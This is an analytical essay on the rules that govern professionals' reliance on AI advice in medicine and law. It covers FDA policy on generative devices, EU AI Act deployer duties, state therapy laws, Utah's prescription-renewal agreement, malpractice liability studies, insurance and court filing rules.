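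Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues for consumers' freedom to use such tools. It describes several as low risk because they do not diagnose disease or recommend treatment directly. That is doubtful for at least one of them, Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah. There is still a good case for not requiring FDA review of low-risk tools, since review costs money and many patients cannot easily see a doctor. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, by clinical safety researchers, also acknowledges the benefit of easier access to care, but warns that the new consumer products have quickly turned theoretical safety concerns into real ones.

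### Where FDA stood in late 2026

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots were outside FDA's purview. The Department of Health and Human Services told it that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work.

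The count of zero is hard to reconcile with UpDoc, a program that helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the FDA cleared it in December 2025, and the company calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model. Patients give the program their data by voice or text and receive new instructions under a plan that their healthcare provider has set. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that patients converse with the product but fixed rules produce the instructions. That may be why the department doesn't count it as generative.

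FDA has also let some companies in its digital health pilot try generative products on patients before authorisation, while the companies collect data on how the products perform. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It would rate the risk of each function by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, FDA treats a cardiovascular risk score as less directive than strongly urging someone to seek emergency care. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on adjusting insulin is high risk, even though both are only information.

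The user matters here too, but as a question of degree. Patient-facing functions may be rated more dangerous because patients can't check the output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that FDA also asks how to treat tools that generalists use in place of specialists. A doctor without cardiology training may judge some cardiac advice little better than a patient could, but under the Cures Act she is a health professional like any other.

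FDA would give little weight to disclaimers under this scheme. Hall Render reports that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive, and that FDA would consider conversations that begin with general information and drift into instructions. But the scheme applies only to functions that already count as devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA left open which generative functions those are, so FDA's discussion paper does not stop a general chatbot from using a disclaimer to avoid regulation as a device.

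Commenters on the paper want that gap resolved in different ways. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants FDA to limit the framework to software that meets the statutory definition. The policy director of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

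The comment period closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA received hundreds of submissions and still planned to develop a policy. That policy may take a long time. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that the main guidance came years later.

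## What duties can be placed on organisations that use AI advice?

The FDA regulates software but not the clinics that use it. Its criteria encourage developers to show doctors the studies behind a recommendation, but making a hospital give its doctors time to read those studies requires a duty on the hospital. Lawmakers in Europe and several US states have placed duties on organisations that use AI, though what they require varies widely. Utah has moved in the opposite direction and lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor.

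### Competent oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. In health care, these are mostly medical devices that an outside body must certify, plus software that triages emergency patients.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

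Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In an emergency department that uses triage software, a nurse who needs a manager's permission to move a patient up the queue lacks the authority, and one looking after forty patients at once arguably lacks the support. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is endangering people, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

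Neither article would apply when the pharmacist asks ChatGPT about Paxlovid and verapamil. Her employer is a deployer, but a general chatbot is not high-risk unless someone intends it for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients would become the provider and take on that role's heavier duties.

The duties in Article 26 of the EU's AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them this year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. No European hospital has to comply with Article 26 yet, so nobody knows how strictly regulators will interpret "competence" or "support".

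### Colorado's duty of care, and what replaced it

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have made developers and deployers of high-risk systems take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the Act also required annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis criticised the law when he signed it. Its start date was delayed from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

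The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law replaces the duty of care and the risk assessments with notices, explanations and a right to ask for human review. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

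The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated systems that materially influence a "consequential decision", meaning one about someone's access to, or terms for, a job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or essential government service. An organisation that uses such a system must tell people so, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must offer as far as is commercially reasonable.

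The statute requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision and training in how to review it. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and know the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced the output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

These duties protect the person a decision is about, not the person who asks a chatbot for advice. A chatbot that only answers questions falls outside the law if nobody markets or sets it up for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids that use. A developer can meet the second condition by adding a line to its terms.

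Clinics are mostly exempt as well. Colorado set out to write the most ambitious deployer duties in the country, but its law now requires less of a doctor who uses AI than of a landlord who does. The law exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, except when they make employment decisions or use a system to decide which patients qualify for financial help. Outside those exceptions, a clinic only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. The law also exempts devices that FDA oversees.

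### Therapy only under a licensed professional

States have gone further in mental health. Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025, and in November 2026 Ruder counted seven states that had done so, the other five being Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, billing and appointment messages. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes keeping notes, analysing anonymised data to follow a client's progress and finding referrals. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it.

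The software may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold a therapeutic conversation with a client or try to detect the client's emotions. The therapist is responsible for whatever it produces, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Companies may not offer the public therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Nevada's law similarly limits therapists to administrative uses of AI and forbids companies to claim that their systems can provide mental health care.

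Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) starts from the Illinois categories and loosens them. Under the text as the state Senate amended it on 8 May 2026, AI may talk therapeutically with a client as long as the therapist takes part in real time, so reading the transcript afterwards is not enough. Therapists may also recommend apps for journaling, mood tracking or breathing exercises, provided that the apps don't diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

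The Senate also removed a provision aimed at companies. In April the Colorado House had passed a version that barred anyone from offering psychotherapy to the public through AI without a licensed professional. The May text only stops companies from claiming that their AI provides psychotherapy, is equivalent to a therapist or keeps conversations confidential as a therapist would. Ruder calls this a ban on AI therapy chatbots, which overstates it. Under the May text a client can still discuss her depression with ChatGPT on her own, but her therapist may not let software counsel her between sessions, even though the therapist is the person best able to notice the software's mistakes.

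California's bill, SB 903, would have both prohibited offering or advertising therapy provided by a companion chatbot and limited licensed professionals to much the same uses of AI as Illinois does, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) shows that the bill also took its name from the Illinois act.

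Supporters and opponents of the California bill both cited the shortage of therapists. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that the bill's sponsor linked the shortage to people's growing use of chatbots, noting that nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few providers. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) quotes TechNet, which represents technology companies, as objecting that the bill would create a "clinician bottleneck", because a professional would have to sign off on software that screens new patients and could shorten their wait for treatment. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which backed the bill, had complained to state regulators about a tool of this kind, an algorithm that the health system Kaiser Permanente was using in mental health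 triage.

The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Both margins were far above the two-thirds needed for an override, but California's legislature almost never overrides a governor, and its two-year session has ended. On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 947, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as forbidding employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss someone.

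### Removing the professional

Utah has a state office that can relax particular rules for an AI company under a written agreement. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose system can now renew prescriptions for Utah patients without a doctor approving each renewal. The system can't start a new treatment, and it can renew only about 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers, ADHD medicines and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone in that class. Doctronic also had to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

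The agreement is still a reliance rule, because it sets the conditions under which a pharmacist may dispense on the system's advice. It moves the check from each decision to the system as a whole. Whether 250 renewals are enough depends on how rare the errors are. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. In a drug class with 20,000 renewals a year, that would mean up to about 240 dangerous ones. Checking a sample of 100 renewals a month afterwards would narrow the range much faster than a single check at the start.

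The published results provide little evidence about prescription renewals. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But those patients had new complaints, whereas the danger in a renewal more often comes from something that has changed since the last one. For example, a patient who takes verapamil and has just started Paxlovid needs a system that asks about new medicines and recognises the interaction. Matching doctors' plans also doesn't show that patients did well.

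H.R. 238, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would go well beyond Utah. Federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law, and a state can't waive that. The bill would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state authorises it and FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. It has no list of drugs, no minimum number of reviewed cases and no insurance requirement, so those protections would depend on FDA and each state. The bill went to committee and will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

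### What a small clinic would pay

Suppose a practice has three clinicians, one receptionist and no lawyer.

| Duty | What the practice would have to do | What a regulator could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Train someone to oversee each high-risk system, follow its instructions, monitor it and keep logs | Training records, logs, who has power to overrule |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Add a general notice for patients, with fuller duties for hiring and financial assistance | The notice, and three years of records where the fuller duties apply |
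| Illinois-style therapy law | Get written consent before recording, review AI drafts, keep therapeutic conversation human | Consent forms, treatment plans, complaints |

Colorado's duty costs almost nothing to meet. The European duty has a fixed cost, because training one overseer takes about as long in a practice of three as in a large hospital department. The hospital can spread that cost over many more patients. In a practice with a single doctor, the same person uses the system and oversees it.

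How much these duties burden a therapist depends on what she wants from the software. Suppose she sees 25 clients a week and needs ten minutes to write up each session, or three minutes to check an AI draft. On these illustrative figures, she still saves almost three hours a week under a duty to review. The Illinois rule on conversation burdens her much more, because it rules out the use that might let her help more people. Colorado's real-time condition is not much better for her, because an hour of supervised AI conversation still takes an hour of her time.

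Getting consent is less of a burden, because under the Colorado text a client has to agree only once unless the purpose or manner of use changes materially. But a therapist can't turn away a client who refuses, so she also has to be able to work without the software.

### Telling compliance from a signature

Organisations can easily fake compliance with a duty to have a person review AI output. California's SB 947 targets employers who rely *solely* on a system, so a company could argue that a manager who clicks "approve" on every dismissal has taken part in the decision. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output closes that gap in principle, but an investigator would still have to prove what the reviewer was thinking.

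One sign of whether people are actually reviewing an AI system's recommendations is how often they overrule them. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong and a conscientious reviewer catches half of the errors, so she overrules about one recommendation in 40. The chance that she would overrule none of 200 is only 0.6%, so a hospital department with that record probably has nobody reviewing the recommendations. But a small clinic with 40 recommendations would show no overrides 36% of the time even if its reviewer were careful. The test also weakens as systems improve. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would overrule none of 200 about 37% of the time.

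Planted errors are a better test when there are few cases to examine. A regulator or auditor could mix ten wrong recommendations into a set of test records and ask the reviewer to check them as usual. Someone who signs without reading would miss all ten, which a reviewer who catches half of such errors would do only about once in a thousand tests. The test has to be kept away from real patients, and a reviewer who knows she is being tested will read more carefully than usual, so a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. None of the laws above requires such a test.

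Colorado's law requires deployers to keep records that show compliance, such as version numbers, change logs and documents about changes made to reduce risk. It doesn't mention how often reviewers overruled the system or how long their reviews took. The attorney general could ask for such data in the rules the law requires him to write.

Enforcement also needs staff. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for it this fiscal year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, he must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the problem before he sues, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that has been rubber-stamping decisions could therefore start reviewing them properly only after it receives notice. In California, the Senate committee expected the licensing boards' costs under SB 903 to vary with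 the number of complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find unread treatment plans, because a client cannot know whether her therapist read one.

Outside auditors may take over some of the work. WilmerHale reports that California, like Connecticut and Virginia, now has a state-recognised framework for independent audits of AI. An auditor could run the planted-error test, but an auditor that the deployer chooses and pays has some reason to make the test easy.

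### Could federal policy override these duties?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but lawsuits can do a lot of damage before a judge rules on the merits.

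Colorado shows how a lawsuit can help weaken these duties. After xAI sued, the attorney general joined the company in asking the court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed. The compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki dates the order to 27 April 2026 and reports that the Justice Department had joined the suit. Less than three weeks later, Governor Polis signed a weaker replacement law. The suit was not the only cause, since industry had lobbied against the original law since 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the court's order also covers replacement legislation from the same session, and bars enforcement over violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The suit could therefore delay the new law too.

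The therapy laws seem harder to override where they govern how licensed therapists practise, because states have long controlled licensing. After *Chiles*, a therapist's lawyers could still argue that a rule about who may hold a therapeutic conversation regulates speech. The parts that bind chatbot companies are more vulnerable, since a federal law on AI products could override them and leave the rules for therapists in place. Illinois would then have strict limits on therapists and few on the chatbots their clients use at home, much like Colorado under the May text.

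## Who pays when a professional relies on AI advice that is wrong?

Illinois's therapy law makes therapists responsible for whatever their software produces. Most American professionals are not covered by such a statute, so if a doctor follows AI advice and the patient is hurt, ordinary malpractice law determines who pays.

Courts have barely begun to apply that law to AI. In October 2025, Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said that no documented US malpractice case had yet centred on AI (Medical Economics, *The new malpractice frontier*, 2025). Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, found only 51 cases of physical injury involving any kind of software. It concluded that developers are hard to hold liable under traditional product law because software is intangible and opaque. Predictions about AI liability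 therefore rest on older malpractice cases and on experiments with mock jurors.

### Two losing combinations out of eight

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzes how existing US law would treat a doctor who gets a recommendation from AI. In its example, a hospital's system suggests a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be standard or nonstandard, it may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may follow or reject it.

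| AI recommends | For this patient, the advice is | The doctor | Result | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows it | Standard dose, patient does well | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects it | Nonstandard dose, patient comes to harm | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows it | Standard dose, patient comes to harm | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Nonstandard dose, patient does well | No |
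| Nonstandard dose | Right | Follows it | Nonstandard dose, patient does well | No |
| Nonstandard dose | Right | Rejects it | Standard dose, patient comes to harm | No |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Follows it | Nonstandard dose, patient comes to harm | Yes |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Standard dose, patient does well | No |

A doctor is liable only when she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed. This can happen whether the AI was right or wrong, so its accuracy alone doesn't determine liability. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues as saying that using AI as a "confirmatory tool" is the safest option legally.

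That can be bad for patients. Suppose the system recommends a nonstandard dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. On the grid's assumptions, a doctor who always follows it harms 20 patients and may have to compensate them all, while a doctor who always ignores it harms 80 and owes nothing.

The grid also depends on the doctor knowing which dose is standard, and a language model can be wrong about that too. In Xu's hypothetical apixaban case, the doctor approved twice the labelled dose because the model cited guideline wording that didn't exist. She thought she was following standard advice, but her case belonged in the seventh row. Confirming a decision with AI is safe only if the doctor can find out what standard care is some other way.

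Standard care can also change. Many states protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, so an AI-recommended dose could become defensible well before most doctors use it. The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of malpractice law also shifts from custom towards reasonable care. According to Medical Economics, it encourages courts to weigh evidence-based guidelines even where ordinary practice lags behind them.

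### What mock jurors decided

Price and colleagues described the law as a judge would explain it, but jurors may not apply it that way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) presented the ovarian cancer case to a representative sample of US adults in March 2020, and 1,356 participants remained after they excluded people who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either a standard 900 mg dose or a nonstandard 4,500 mg dose and the doctor accepted or rejected it. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a high score suggests a low risk of liability.

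In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 study with 1,202 US adults. They added 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German academic hospitals, because German courts usually rely on medical experts appointed by the judge.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
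|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Under the traditional rule, a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice and gives the standard dose should be safe from liability, but participants in the 2020 study rated her below a doctor who accepted the nonstandard dose. Averaged over the four versions, accepting the AI's advice raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68.

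Hindsight may explain part of that. Every patient came to harm, so the AI was always wrong when the doctor accepted its advice and always right when she rejected it. Participants may have blamed her for turning down the dose that would have helped, rather than for disagreeing with a machine. Real jurors also know the outcome, but they hear experts argue about the standard of care, and the participants did not.

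Tobia and colleagues predicted that jurors would favour accepting AI advice more strongly as AI became common, but the preference was weaker in the 2023 results. Accepting the advice added 0.42 points to the ratings, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. American ratings for accepting and rejecting the nonstandard dose were statistically equivalent. The wording of the question differed slightly between the studies, which might explain some of the drop. The German doctors gave the highest scores to colleagues who accepted the advice, whether or not it was standard, so expert judges may be no harsher than jurors on a doctor who follows AI advice.

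Radiology raises a different problem, because the AI's output can be used as evidence of what the doctor should have seen. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Some participants were also told how often scans that the AI calls clear contain an abnormality. When the AI had missed the bleed, that information cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

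The same group later found that mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, nobody yet knows whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit make doctors check?

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a bleed, with an AI system that flags 90% of bleeds and 10% of clear scans. It flags 108 scans, 99 of them wrongly. She correctly dismisses 95 false alarms, sparing those patients a needless follow-up, but also dismisses one real bleed. A jury will hear only about the missed bleed, and in the *NEJM AI* experiment nearly three-quarters of jurors sided against a radiologist in that position. If she had sent all 108 patients for more tests, nobody would have had much reason to sue.

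When an AI wrongly calls a scan clear and a doctor agrees, the AI's mistake becomes a partial defence for hers, so she has less reason to search for what it missed. Disagreeing also takes more work. Medical Economics advises doctors to note when AI informed their thinking, but to explain their reasoning when they disagree with it. These incentives encourage doctors to go along with the AI because agreement is easier to justify later.

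Liability probably improves the checking of drug doses and interactions more than that of images or risk scores, because doctors can quickly check doses and interactions against an independent standard. A doctor who hears that a colleague was sued over the apixaban dose has a reason to read the label next time, but no such document exists for a shadow on a scan. However, these experiments observed jurors, and doctors may respond differently.

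Radiologists would also be freer to disagree with the AI if juries routinely heard its error rates, but someone has to measure and disclose those rates. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants laws that make AI companies publish performance data.

### The hospital's share

A US hospital normally pays for the negligence of its employees, who include most nurses. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and to hold the hospital liable for their negligence, patients generally have to show that it presented the doctor as its own and that they relied on that.

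A hospital can also be negligent, for example by adopting a tool without vetting it. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) describes a hypothetical young man who is sent home after a predictive algorithm analyzes his blood results and suggests he is healthy enough to leave. He dies of cardiac arrest six weeks later, and it emerges that the algorithm ignored his family history. The doctor who discharged him might have acted as most colleagues would. The hospital had more opportunity to find out that the algorithm left out family history, and could have told its doctors to ask about it.

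The law is unsettled on how much a hospital must test the products used on its patients. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to make a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants that a surgeon had chosen, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated them. The judges worried that a duty to investigate might add cost and only duplicate the FDA's work. That worry is much weaker for decision support software that Congress exempted from FDA review, because the FDA has not reviewed it.

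Some hospitals have written their own liability rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital that makes developers liable for proven design flaws and for known errors they fail to correct. Clinicians are liable for the harm if they override a correct recommendation or skip the required verification. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, a panel of administrators, the developer and independent experts divides the blame. A clinician in doubt is therefore better off agreeing with the AI, because she might share the loss if it is wrong but would bear the loss herself if she wrongly overruled it. This hospital holds the doctor responsible in the sixth row of the grid, where US law would probably protect her.

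The AMA's November 2026 policy would put more of the burden on institutions. Bettelheim and Owens report that the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be held responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the developer and the clinic may shift the loss after a court has divided it. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the clinic. If the clinic signed an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses, it has to reimburse the developer's $600,000 and so pays the full $1 million. A liability cap can have nearly the same effect. If the patient collects the whole award from the clinic, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of $20,000, the clinic is left paying $980,000.

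The patient never signed that contract, so she can still sue both companies. But a developer that has passed its losses on has less reason to reduce its model's errors. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, uses the term "liability sinks" for people in the clinic's position. Patient Safety Learning reports that Glenn Cohen, one of the scholars behind the grid, has warned that such agreements may also complicate patients' lawsuits.

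Some developers accept the risk. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for it and assumes liability for injuries it causes. This also shows hospitals that the company trusts its product. A clinic with three clinicians and no lawyer is unlikely to negotiate such terms with a large developer that doesn't offer them.

Whether there is money to pay a claim depends on insurance. Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, found in September that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which leaves policyholders to argue that the general wording covers them. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional services and are what a software company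 would normally rely on. Alan Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the scope of these exclusions. If a policy excludes all harm "arising out of" AI, an insurer could try to apply the exclusion to a doctor's own mistake because AI had typed up her notes.

Malpractice insurers have been more cautious. In October 2025, The Doctors Company had no AI exclusion, but Srivastava said that some other insurers were adding riders for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting cover to FDA-approved uses. Under the Cures Act, software that meets all four of FDA's criteria isn't a device, so it has no FDA-approved use, and such a rider might not cover a doctor who chose it.

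If the developer has little money and its insurance policy excludes AI, the patient may have to prove that her doctor was negligent and collect from the doctor's insurer. The AMA wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, as Utah required of Doctronic.

### Dividing the loss by who made the decision

Several proposals would divide liability according to how much of the decision the AI made. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* sorts medical AI into four levels. Doctors would be responsible in proportion to the control they keep over the decision, and less responsible the more opaque the algorithm is. At the lowest level, where the software only presents objective facts, the doctor would remain fully responsible. Under Xu's similar proposal for the US, the developer's liability would rise as meaningful human review declines.

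Control is hard to measure, though. A doctor who must approve every recommendation formally keeps full control, but in Xu's suicide-risk example the clinicians accepted 99% of the "low-risk" ratings. If the law went by the level of control a system officially gives the doctor, a developer could reduce its liability by adding an approval button. Going by how clinicians use the system would be fairer, but courts would need its logs, which the developer usually designs.

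*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) is an economic model of liability when courts can reward care only if the record shows it, and a developer can design the record as well as the recommendation. Software might, for instance, log that a doctor ticked "I have reviewed the sources" without logging whether she opened them. Chan finds that the best rule depends on what the record reveals. It may be no liability, strict liability, negligence, a split according to fault, a safe harbour that protects anyone who follows set steps, or a warranty from the developer.

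The AMA's proposal is closer to a safe harbour for doctors. It would protect them from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. An accompanying brief, described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), gives developers and health care organisations responsibilities of their own. Much depends on who decides what "as intended" means. OpenAI tells clinicians to verify what they read, so a doctor who relied on an unverified answer from its clinician edition arguably didn't use it as intended. A developer could therefore reduce the doctor's protection by adding instructions. But if "as intended" meant only using the right product for the right kind of patient, the protection could remove the doctor's main financial reason to check the answer.

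Surgeons may be less eager to share the blame. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from a surgeons' society, reports that surgeons generally accept being "captain of the ship". Medical Economics describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons mostly took the same view, though some wanted shared accountability when a surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly.

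### When is it negligent not to ask?

In 2019 the legal scholar Michael Froomkin and two colleagues predicted that once machines were demonstrably better diagnosticians than people, malpractice law would require their use in some fields. They feared that doctors would then lose the skills needed to notice when a system went wrong. Some systems may already be better diagnosticians than people. In an October 2026 study in *Science*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials.

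Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law an AI tool's better statistics don't by themselves create a duty to use it. Courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. Berz would recognise a duty to use an AI tool only after an institution has validated and endorsed it, and only if doctors have enough evidence to judge the tool before adopting it and some means of interpreting each result.

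One of Berz's reasons is that a good average can hide systematic harm to a minority. A system could be right for 95% of patients overall, but for 96% of the majority and only 76% of a group that makes up a twentieth of them. A doctor who is right 90% of the time in both groups should defer to the system for the majority but not for the smaller group. She can do that only if someone has published separate figures for each group.

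A doctor who refuses a good tool out of habit could still fail the second part of the English test. Berz notes that courts have examined doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology where a small chance of serious harm made that choice illogical. A doctor who departs from an official guideline also has to explain why, so ignoring a guideline that recommended a particular AI tool would require a reason.

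In the United States, a duty to use AI will probably arrive one specialty at a time, as the law professor David Simon told Medical Economics, and will depend partly on how many colleagues use a tool. That could be unfair to small practices if courts base the standard on what large hospitals can afford. The duty will also probably begin with narrow tools. Today, a pharmacist who prescribed Paxlovid without consulting the label, an interaction checker or any other source, and so missed its interaction with verapamil, would be in trouble, but one who checked the label and never asked ChatGPT would not.

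## How do reliance rules work for legal advice?

Lawyers, like doctors, may ask a chatbot anything, and courts and licensing bodies punish them if they rely on a wrong answer without checking it. People without a licence may act on a chatbot's legal advice in their own cases. But US states generally forbid them to advise anyone else on a case, and courts have not settled whether that ban applies to a company whose chatbot gives the advice.

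### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to everyone who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case, including people who represent themselves. By filing it, they certify that after a reasonable inquiry they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. They also certify that they aren't filing it to harass someone or run up costs. Rule 11 doesn't mention AI, but it covers filings prepared with AI, because a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist has not made a reasonable inquiry, wherever she got the citation.

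A judge who finds a breach of Rule 11 may impose a sanction sufficient to deter a repeat, such as a reprimand, a fine or, if the other side asks for it, payment of the legal costs that the breach caused. Before asking the judge for sanctions, the other side must give the filer 21 days to withdraw the paper. A malpractice claim requires an injured client, but a judge can impose Rule 11 sanctions even if the filing harmed nobody.

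The American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The ABA doesn't discipline lawyers itself, but most states base their rules on its model rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer must understand roughly what a tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. She needs the client's informed consent before she enters confidential information into a tool that learns from its users. If she bills by the hour, she may charge only for the time she worked, so the client benefits from any time AI saves.

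The opinion doesn't require a lawyer to read every contract in a large set if she has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. Utah takes much the same approach to Doctronic's prescription renewals, and it has the same weakness here, because a small sample can miss a high error rate. If she checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the tool could still get up to 14% of summaries wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

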